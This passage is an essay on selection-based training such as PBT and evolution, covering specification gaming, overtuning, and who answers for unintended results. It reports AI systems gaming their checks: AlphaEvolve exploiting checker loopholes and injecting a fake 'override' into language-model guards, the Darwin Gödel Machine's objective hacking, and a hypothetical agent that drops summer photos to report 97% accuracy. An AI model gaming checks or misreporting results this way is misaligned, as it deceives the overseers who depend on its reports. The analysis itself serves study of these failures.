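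If the loop has a goal, the agents it produces may not share it. In Capture the Flag, the loop's goal would be winning, while each agent is rewarded for events such as picking up a flag. A trained agent may pursue something different from either, or nothing at all. DeepMind's 2019 account treats an agent's rewards as its goals when it describes internal rewards as letting agents "generate their own internal goals", but an agent trained with a reward for capturing flags does not necessarily want to capture them.

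In the game without opponents, one capture was enough to win, since nobody could score against the team. The full agents, with fast and slow memory, still averaged 37 captures a match. This looks more like pursuing captures than pursuing victory, but the agents had always faced opponents before and may simply have played as they usually did.

Liu and colleagues looked for what drove their footballers by examining each player's second network, which learned to predict the different kinds of reward. In one passage of play that ended in a goal, the predicted reward for running towards the ball was the largest overall. The reward for moving the ball towards the goal became important at the first kick, and the reward for scoring became important only around the final shot.

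Those predictions aren't necessarily the player's aims, because a different network chooses its actions, and the player can accurately predict a reward without acting to get it. If they were its aims, the player would mostly want to chase the ball, which the researchers had included only as a step towards playing well.

The standard players also learned to pass, although none of their rewards was for passing. In one test, a player had the ball deep in its own half and a teammate was on one wing. The fully trained players kicked towards the teammate's side 60% of the time, compared with less than half early in training. They also predicted more reward for scoring when the ball went that way.

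This suggests that the players pass in order to score, but passing could also be a habit that training strengthened because it used to lead to scoring. Pairing a player with a teammate who never shoots would help to tell the two apart. The players have a memory within each match, so one that passes in order to score might stop after a few wasted passes, while one that passes from habit would carry on.

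## Reports of results that no one had asked for

Nobody rewarded the footballers for passing, but the result was welcome. Selection on a score has also produced results that developers did not want, some of which had excellent scores.

### Pedestrian detection at Waymo

*How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes a mild example from a joint project in which the self-driving car company Waymo tried PBT with DeepMind. The network had to draw boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in a car's sensor data. Waymo wanted the network's recall, the share of real pedestrians it finds, to stay above 99%, with as few false alarms as possible.

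The target needs both halves because a network can find every pedestrian by drawing boxes everywhere, or avoid false alarms by drawing one box around the most obvious pedestrian. The outer loop can rank networks directly by the combination, and Chen calls the ability to use such complicated measures a chief advantage of PBT. Selection can therefore bring training closer to what developers care about, as well as further from it.

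The engineers first had to make the score reliable and fast to compute. They ranked the networks on a validation set and kept a third set of examples for the final check. PBT needed new scores every 15 minutes, so they spread the evaluation over hundreds of machines.

During the experiments, the engineers noticed that the loop kept discarding networks that would have improved later, the same greediness that Doulazmi and colleagues later measured in long runs. Chen describes three remedies. A larger population gives such networks a better chance of surviving, dividing the population into "niches" limits competition to networks in the same group, and fitness sharing gives an advantage to networks that differ from the rest. Under fitness sharing, an unusual network can outrank a slightly better detector, so the engineers had made the loop's score a worse measure of detection in order to end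 up with a better detector.

The final networks gave 24% fewer false alarms than a hand-tuned equivalent, with recall still high. As an invented example, if the hand-tuned network found 990 of 1,000 pedestrians and drew 500 false boxes, about 66% of its boxes would be correct. If it found the same number of pedestrians but drew only 380 false boxes, about 72% would be correct. Chen also reports that the schedule PBT found beat Waymo's previous network with half the training time and resources. Chen's report is a company's short account of its own project, and it doesn't separate the effects of the three remedies or include how much results varied between runs.

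### Three cases from digital evolution

Waymo's score measured roughly the right thing too early, whereas the scores in many older reports measured the wrong thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He built them from simulated blocks and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole, and that they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of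 the pole into the air. Karl Sims had met a similar problem in 1994, when he scored creatures by their speed over the ground and got tall ones that fell over. He solved it by letting each creature collapse before scoring began.

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, the self-copying programs that Clune and colleagues used to study mutation rates. He wanted to study how the organisms come to tolerate harmful mutations, without faster replication interfering. So he paused the program at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

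The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Any mutant that happened to stop replicating when it received those inputs passed the test, however fast it replicated elsewhere, so the test selected for organisms that replicated quickly only outside it. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

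Ofria had added a rule about which organisms survive, and the population adapted to it as it did to the rest of its environment. This did not require any organism to know that it was being tested.

A group at the University of Freiburg got its surprise from an evolution strategy trained on the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In one solution, the player completes the first level in a particular sequence, and the game then fails to move on. The platforms blink and the points keep coming. The best known score for such programs rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug. The case counts against any general claim that evolution strategies avoid loopholes, which Qiu and colleagues suggested for language models on the basis of one simple reward. (Whether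 it was an unwanted result is debatable, since the researchers had asked for points and got them.)

### Mutations written by a language model

The same problem has long occurred in systems that evolve programs. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by mutating it, ranked candidates by how many tests they passed. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. The researchers became suspicious when many perfect scores appeared at once, and found that the programs were still broken.

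AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, replaces random mutation with a language model. It keeps a population of programs, has the model rewrite some of the best, and scores the new versions with a checking program the user supplies. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them and equalled it in 36.

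AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding loopholes in the checking programs. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians, describes an example in his blog post *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers store most distances only approximately, so the first checker accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve soon placed many of the corners so close together that their distances passed as equal. The score that Georgiev and colleagues describe in the paper scales every polygon to the same overall width and divides the error by the square of the shortest side, so halving that side makes the penalty four times as large. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner had four.

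Another problem is to find the largest sofa that can get round a corner in a corridor. If the checker looks only at separate moments, a sofa can pass through a wall between one moment and the next. Simulated soft robots in the 2018 collection had benefited from the same kind of gap. They sank into the floor between two time steps, and the program's correction pushed them. The mathematicians counted only the parts of each sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve still did well, and for a three-dimensional corridor it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

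Written instructions to AlphaEvolve did not prevent such results. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an $n \times n$ grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. For $n = 2025$, an easy arrangement uses 4,048 tiles and the best uses 2,112. Georgiev and colleagues told the language model to find a method for every $n$, but scored its programs only on values of $n$ that are perfect squares, such as 2025. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all perfect squares. For other values of $n$, a program from one of these runs was sometimes optimal and sometimes not. The researchers had not tried to reward a general method, so the programs did not cheat the scoring, but they fit it more closely than they fit the instructions.

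In one case, the evolved programs had to question three guards, each played by a cheap language model. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the program may ask two yes-or-no questions. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 because the models playing the guards made mistakes on its complicated questions. Simpler wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then output a comment proposing to "attack the framework of the simulation itself", and later programs earned the full $110 by telling the guards that an override had suspended their roles and that they must now answer truthfully.

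Unlike the exploits of Krcah's creatures, this one began as a plan in words. The language model that writes the mutations wrote the plan, and the outer loop only kept whatever scored higher. Such a model can propose in one step an exploit that random changes might never produce, so this kind of loop may need better checkers than the older ones did. In a related guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs got a cheap model to reveal the answer, and the mathematicians responded by limiting that model's replies to "yes" or "no".

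The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves programs that write code, including changes to their own code. It keeps an archive of many earlier versions from which new ones can branch. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one version scored highly for fixing a fault it had not really fixed. The developers call this objective hacking, and found that it happened more often when the programs could see the functions that scored them, so hiding those functions seems to help. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by a measure of whole clades, each made up of a version and its descendants. That could make the search less greedy, but it would not by itself correct a flawed score, because descendants can exploit the same flaw.

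People still have to design better checkers. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve on three further problems, lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the mathematician's tasks.

### Why the cases give no rate

People told these stories because they were striking, so the stories can't show how often selection finds loopholes. Lehman and Clune's group asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution did what the researchers wanted. The AlphaEvolve work has a known total of 67 problems, and the report on it includes failures as well as successes, but not the number of problems that produced exploits.

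There must also be cases that nobody noticed. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to map underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and was delighted with the scores until an expert in seismic data said the layouts were impossible. Without the expert, this would have looked like a success. So the published cases could make loopholes seem more or less common than they are.

The stories also don't show that selection is more prone to exploits than gradient descent. Gradient training produced both the easy tests in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues and the strings of nonsense in the one by Qiu and colleagues. A fair comparison would give both kinds of training the same faulty checker and the same computing time, repeat each many times, and count the exploits. Krueger and colleagues could compare training with and without PBT because they had built the incentive into their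 simulated recommenders themselves, but a collection of accidents has no such control.

### The best of many noisy scores

One kind of misleading result is common enough to measure, and it requires neither a loophole nor a goal. Suppose 40 training runs produce equally good networks, and the score of each is its true quality plus random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that all 40 stay below $x$ points is

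$$\Phi(x)^{40},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single error does. For $x = 1$ this is about one in a thousand, so the best run almost always looks at least a point better than it is. For $x = 2.1$ it is about a half. On average the best of the 40 scores is 2.16 points too high, although choosing that run gained nothing.

If the runs really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true quality also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ points, and the best of 40 runs scores about 3.1 points above average, with half of that lead due to luck.

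Besides being too optimistic about a reasonable choice, the developers can end up with a worse network than one they already had. Suppose the first of 40 runs has a true quality of 80 and the other 39 have 79, with the same error as before. The best score among the 39 will average about 81.1, so the first run will have the highest score only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, the developers will replace it with a network that is one point worse but has a higher reported score.

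Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this second problem overtuning. They define it as the difference in true performance between the setting a search finally selects and the best setting that led on validation score at any point in the search. To find out how common it is, they re-analysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches, all of which used random settings or a fixed grid. They used performance on separate test data as the measure of true performance. They excluded searches in which tuning had improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which were about 38.5% of the total.

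About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning. In 70%, it took away less than a tenth of the improvement that the search could have kept. But in about 10% it took away more than the whole improvement, so the selected setting was worse than the first one tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected over half of the searches and was severe in more than 15%.

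A more sophisticated search may overfit more and still be worth using. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets, in which Bayesian optimisation produced more overstated results than random search, but the settings it chose still performed slightly better on new data. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the overstatement that came from picking the best score, but the part that came from the search adapting to the validation data could persist. A 2019 study found little sign of serious overfitting in competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, where entrants submit many models to the same public test. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) warns that overtuning may appear only after a search has tried many settings, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a remedy.

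These figures don't carry over directly to PBT, because random and grid searches copy no weights. How much copying matters should depend on where the error in the scores comes from. In reinforcement learning, each round usually scores a worker on newly played episodes, so a lucky worker may spread once, but its copies have no advantage in the next round. If every round uses the same validation examples, a network that happens to suit them keeps its advantage and passes it on with its weights. Later rounds can add to that advantage. A PBT run with 40 workers and 200 rounds also scores networks on those examples 8,000 times rather than 40. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, not a measured effect, but it is a good reason for the third set of examples that Waymo's engineers kept out of the competition.

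Testing on new examples also helps to show whether a bad result came from chance or from a flawed scoring measure. A network that won by luck, or by suiting particular validation examples, will usually do worse on new ones. With Krcah's somersaulting creatures the scoring measure was at fault, so they would have scored just as well in another trial, and he found the problem only by watching them.

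## Whose intention the results carry out

Krcah chose the score that led to somersaulting creatures, but he did not intend them to somersault. Even when a selection process works well, people choose only some features of the result.

### What people chose and what they left open

In the 2017 translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues chose BLEU as the score and set the conditions of the search. Copying and random changes then produced the dropout schedule and determined which of the 32 starting networks the final one descended from.

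Other features of a winning network may have nothing to do with the score. Suppose an early leader usually translates "however" as *allerdings*, while the other networks usually use *jedoch*, and the human reference translations use the two words equally often. Using *allerdings* doesn't raise the leader's BLEU score. But workers copy whole networks, so if this network's descendants replace the others, they will all usually use *allerdings*.

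| Feature of the run | What determined it |
|---|---|
| The score, the number of workers, the interval, the settings open to change | The researchers |
| The dropout schedule and the surviving lineage | Copying and random changes, guided by the score and partly by luck |
| A preference for *allerdings* | Nobody; it came with the copied weights |

The dropout schedule is partly the researchers' doing as well. They wanted a schedule and chose to let dropout vary, but they did not specify the schedule itself.

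### Darwin's two kinds of breeding

Animal breeders also plan some features of their animals and not others. Darwin's *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* distinguishes methodical selection from unconscious selection. In methodical selection, a breeder works "with a distinct object in view", such as a new strain better than any other in the country. In unconscious selection, people just try to own and breed from the best animals. For example, a man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs with no wish to change the breed, but over many generations this practice changes it.

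Darwin also describes two sheep breeders, Buckley and Burgess, who each kept a flock descended purely from the stock of the eighteenth-century breeder Robert Bakewell. After more than fifty years, the flocks looked like different varieties, although neither man had set out to create one.

PBT resembles methodical selection for whatever the score measures. Before the run, Waymo's engineers could have said whether any given network met their target for detecting pedestrians.

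For the schedule and the network's inner workings, PBT is closer to unconscious selection. Before the translation run, nobody could have said whether a tenfold rise in dropout would count as a success. Two runs with the same score but different random numbers may end with quite different networks, just as the two flocks ended with different sheep.

Developers use PBT to change the networks, whereas the owner of pointers doesn't expect the breed to change, so the comparison isn't exact. Developers are more like someone who is trying to breed the fastest possible dog and doesn't care what it looks like. If long legs make dogs faster, this breeder will end up with long-legged dogs without having asked for them.

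### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The long legs spread because they made dogs faster, whereas *allerdings* spread only because a good network happened to use it. Sober introduced a distinction for such cases in 1984 and explains it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. There is selection *of* any trait that spreads along with the successful organisms, even if it makes no difference to their success. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. If animals with hearts outcompete animals without them, there is selection *of* both traits, but selection *for* pumping only.

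Sober also illustrates this with a toy. It contains balls of three sizes, each size a different colour, and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes it, the small green balls fall to the bottom and the big red ones stay at the top. The toy selects green balls, but for their size. The example shows that "selection for" describes a cause and does not require a purpose.

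PBT selects for a trait if the trait causes other workers to copy the network more often. We don't know whether it selected for the rise in dropout, because the rise could have spread with a network that was copied for other reasons. We know more about the learning-rate schedule. When Dalibard and Jaderberg replayed it on a new network, that network did about as well as the original, so the schedule as a whole seems to have caused most of the result, although some of its changes may have made no difference.

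### Whether selection needs a mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Their argument concerns traits that always occur together in a population, and so spread together, like pumping and thumping. If selection was for pumping alone, then something has to make it true that pumping would have spread without thumping, and that thumping would not have spread without pumping.

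In Sober's reconstruction, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that selection could be for pumping and not for thumping only if natural selection has a mind that can consider the traits separately, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours. Natural selection has no mind, and they argue that there are no such laws because whether a trait helps an animal depends so much on the circumstances. They therefore reject the claim that selection was for pumping and not for thumping.

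Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected when their argument was summarised as something like the claim that only a mind can select for one of two such traits. The blog Why Evolution Is True, in *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an "egregious misreading"* (2010), reproduces their complaint that Okasha had misread them on this point. Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Sober on Natural Selection and Laws on Bloggingheads TV* (2010) takes their main claim to be that there are no laws of selection-for. Sober replies that they also deny the difference itself, and quotes their book's statement that "natural selection cannot distinguish between coextensive phenotypic traits".

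Sober's main reply is that selection-for is ordinary causation, which his opponents agree science can investigate. If whisky with ice makes someone tipsy, they can find out why by drinking the whisky without the ice and then the melted ice without the whisky. Biologists test genes in much the same way, by disabling one at a time. The experimenters have minds, but the causal facts they discover would be true even if no one had thought of them.

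He also thinks that the argument against laws is weak. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the positions and masses of many other bodies, and there is still a law of gravity. Biology has general results too, such as Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. In a population with random mating, where sons and daughters cost the same to raise, an excess of males creates selection for having daughters. (In this model the population creates its own selection pressure. The same happened in Capture the Flag, where an agent's chance of winning depended on how the other agents played.)

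Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that a sieve has no fixed target. A cook sieves flour to get the smallest pieces and a prospector pans for gold to get the largest, so what the sieve sorts for depends on what its user wants. Sober agrees, but says that in both cases the sieve sorts by size, not colour. In PBT, even the direction doesn't depend on what the user wants, because `exploit` copies high scorers. In the earlier example of the reversed score, PBT selected for bad play, whatever the developers wanted.

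### Two networks with the same score

Because the scoring function is written down, we can apply both arguments to a specific case. Suppose a company uses PBT to train a wolf alarm for sheep farms. The network has to tell wolves from dogs in photographs, and the validation set has 250 photographs of each. The company has overlooked that all the wolves are standing on snow and all the dogs on grass. Network A relies on the animal's shape and network B on the snow. Each classifies 475 of the 500 photographs correctly (95%), and every other network scores between 81% and 85%.

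Suppose that B also responds strongly to fences, and that all its descendants have inherited both traits. To find out which trait was selected for, the developers can disable each response in turn and run `eval` again. If B's score falls to 50% without the response to snow but stays at 95% without the response to fences, the response to snow was selected for. This would be true even if the developers had never noticed either trait. The networks and the scoring code determine what score B would have had without each trait, so no mind has to consider the traits separately. Sober seems to be right about this.

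Comparing A and B is harder, because wolves and snow always occur together in the photographs. Detecting shapes causes A's high score and detecting snow causes B's, so the loop selects for both. If another worker has to copy one of them, the choice is random. Running `eval` again gives the same two scores. Nothing in the loop makes it a search for wolf detectors rather than snow detectors. B counts as a mistake only because the developers wanted a wolf detector.

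The developers can make this difference affect which networks are copied by adding photographs to the scoring set. Suppose they add 100, some of wolves on grass and some of dogs on snow. A gets 93 right and B gets 6. A's total is now 568 out of 600, or about 95%, and B's is 481, or about 80%. If the other networks still score above 81%, B is last and soon disappears. The developers preferred A all along, but their preference had no effect on the copying until they changed what the score measured.

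### Intention under a description

Suppose instead that the company never adds those photographs and sells B. Did it intend to sell a snow detector? The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that a person can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. A man may be sawing a plank that belongs to Smith without knowing that it is Smith's. He is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, although it is the same act. One of Anscombe's tests is to ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank. If he answers that he wasn't aware he was, then he isn't doing it intentionally under that description.

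Developers who use PBT intend to get whatever network scores best. In the example, that network relies on snow, but it doesn't follow that they intended to get a network that relies on snow. If someone asked them why they were selling a network that relies on snow, they would say they didn't know they were. The translation researchers could have given the same answer if asked during the run why they were raising dropout.

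People can intentionally reuse a schedule that nobody intended in the original run. In Dalibard and Jaderberg's ImageNet search, nobody chose the times at which PBT cut the learning rate, but Dalibard and Jaderberg later replayed the schedule deliberately.

However, the developers have a weaker excuse than the man with the plank, because he didn't know whose it was, whereas they deliberately left the result open. A customer who orders whatever the chef recommends and gets tripe didn't intend to order tripe, but can't complain that the waiter brought the wrong dish. Developers who ask for whatever scores best are also aware that they don't know what they will get, so they have reason to examine it before they use it.

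### What the developers could have known

How much blame developers deserve for an unwanted result also depends on whether they could have expected it. Several teams have described how PBT with short intervals cuts the learning rate too early, so anyone who uses it that way now can expect this problem. A developer may accept it in return for a faster search without wanting it.

Other results are foreseeable but not foreseen, meaning that the developers didn't expect them but would have if they had taken reasonable care. The wolf alarm's reliance on snow is an example, since anyone who looked through the photographs could have noticed that the wolves were all on snow. A result is unforeseeable if reasonable care would not have revealed it. The Q\*bert bug that the evolution strategy exploited seems to be an example, since even the game's original developers didn't know about it.

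Researchers can foresee more as others publish their experience. After Sims described his falling creatures in 1994, researchers had reason to watch for similar tricks. Whether a result was foreseeable also depends on how specifically we describe it. Although nobody could have predicted the exact bug in Q\*bert, the researchers could have predicted that the search might find one. That was enough reason to watch the best players before trusting their scores.

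### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that nobody may be justly responsible for some of the things learning machines do. On his account, people are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do. If the machine behaves as described there, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.

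A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns an office building's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach their minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

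Matthias treats evolutionary methods as steps in programmers' gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line controls everything the program does. The designer of a neural network still chooses its structure and what its inputs and outputs mean. A genetic algorithm breeds solutions from random strings of symbols, but its designer still chooses the symbols, such as "left" and "right" for a route through a maze. In genetic programming, the program itself evolves, and Matthias thinks the designer loses even that minimal control. The programmer changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

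PBT did not exist in 2004, but on this scale it would come slightly beyond an ordinary neural network, because the designers still choose the structure, inputs and outputs but no longer choose the schedule of settings. AlphaEvolve is closer to genetic programming, since its population consists of programs.

But Matthias's argument works best for machines that keep learning while people use them, like the elevators. He thinks useful machines will increasingly have to do this. A PBT run normally ends before anyone uses the network, and if the weights then stay fixed, the developers can test the finished network before they release it. They can find out a good deal about what it does, even if they don't understand how it works.

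One reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for the choices they still make, beginning with the choice of metric. Another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, supports this reply better than it supports his own view. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't responsible for the false alarms because the programmer did everything possible to prevent the more dangerous error. But the programmer also chose how many false alarms to accept. Nobody could have known which healthy patients would get a false diagnosis, but those patients can still reasonably ask why the designers chose that trade-off.

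People also choose the tests and decide when to release the product. Suppose the wolf alarm stays silent one night in July and wolves kill 40 sheep. Nobody designed the alarm to rely on snow, but people at the company collected the photographs and decided that 95% on them was good enough. If the manual had warned that the company had tested the alarm only on photographs with snow, a farmer who used it in July would have taken on some of the responsibility, on Matthias's own account of manuals.

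Matthias comes close to this reply in a footnote, where he says the elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. This defence is reasonable for a vehicle on Mars, which has to deal with terrain nobody has seen, but it doesn't help the wolf-alarm company, which could have waited until summer to test its product.

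He also says that statistics don't answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error. But a manufacturer that knows the error rate can estimate how much harm to expect, and so decide whether to sell the product and how much to set aside for compensation.

Some of the gap remains. If the company had tested the alarm in every season and it had still failed because of a quirk that no reasonable test would have found, blaming anyone would be unfair. Blame can also be hard to assign if different people chose the score, the photographs and the release date, each relying on the others. But the company could still owe the farmer an explanation, a repair and perhaps some money. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because the law can require a company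 to pay for damage that was nobody's fault. The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* (2023) reports that Matthias later said closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### When AI agents set up the search

These replies assume that people choose the metric, the tests and the time of release. AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) can now do some of this work.

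In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an estimate that its own model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from below 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These figures are self-reported, the work was done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it wants outside evaluators to monitor such measurements.

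More recently, METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

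Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help other companies go faster.

Other Anthropic figures suggest that people still make many of the decisions. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents began to work more hours than Anthropic's employees in March 2026, but spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A long wait may still end with someone giving approval without much thought. None of these figures measures how often an agent chooses the score for a training run or decides which network to keep.

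Suppose agents did this routinely, and the wolf-alarm company tells one on Friday to produce a reliable alarm by Monday. The agent runs 20 PBT searches with different scores and sets of photographs, then reports the best result, an alarm with 97% accuracy. The search that produced it used only winter photographs. The agent had removed the summer ones, noting in its log that they were blurry and lowered the accuracy.

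The agent has now selected the score as well as the network. The 97% is the highest of 20 figures that don't all measure the same thing, so it is weak evidence that this alarm is better than the others. In Darwin's terms, the search has become more methodical, because the agent worked towards something definite. But the agent's aim was a high figure by Monday, and the company wanted an alarm that works in summer.

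The company's intention is also further from the result than before. The manager intended to get whatever alarm the agent judged best, and the agent planned to keep whatever scored best, so neither specified anything about snow. Whether the agent intended anything is debatable, but it recorded its reason for removing the summer photographs in a log the manager could have read. Before AlphaEvolve's programs began to deceive the simulated guards, it likewise wrote that it would attack the simulation. A random mutation comes with no such explanation, so in this respect an agent's choices may be easier to foresee than those of the older searches.

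This helps only if the log is accurate and somebody reads it. Matthias warned that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has information they lack, and an agent that runs 20 searches in a weekend may do both.

The company is still responsible for letting the agent choose the score and for selling the alarm because of the 97%. It could have set aside photographs from every season, kept the agent from seeing or changing them, and refused to sell any alarm that did badly on them. If it had also let the agent choose the final test and approve the sale, people's only decision would have been to hand over the project, and they would have made it knowing far less about what they might get than Jaderberg and colleagues did when they chose BLEU.
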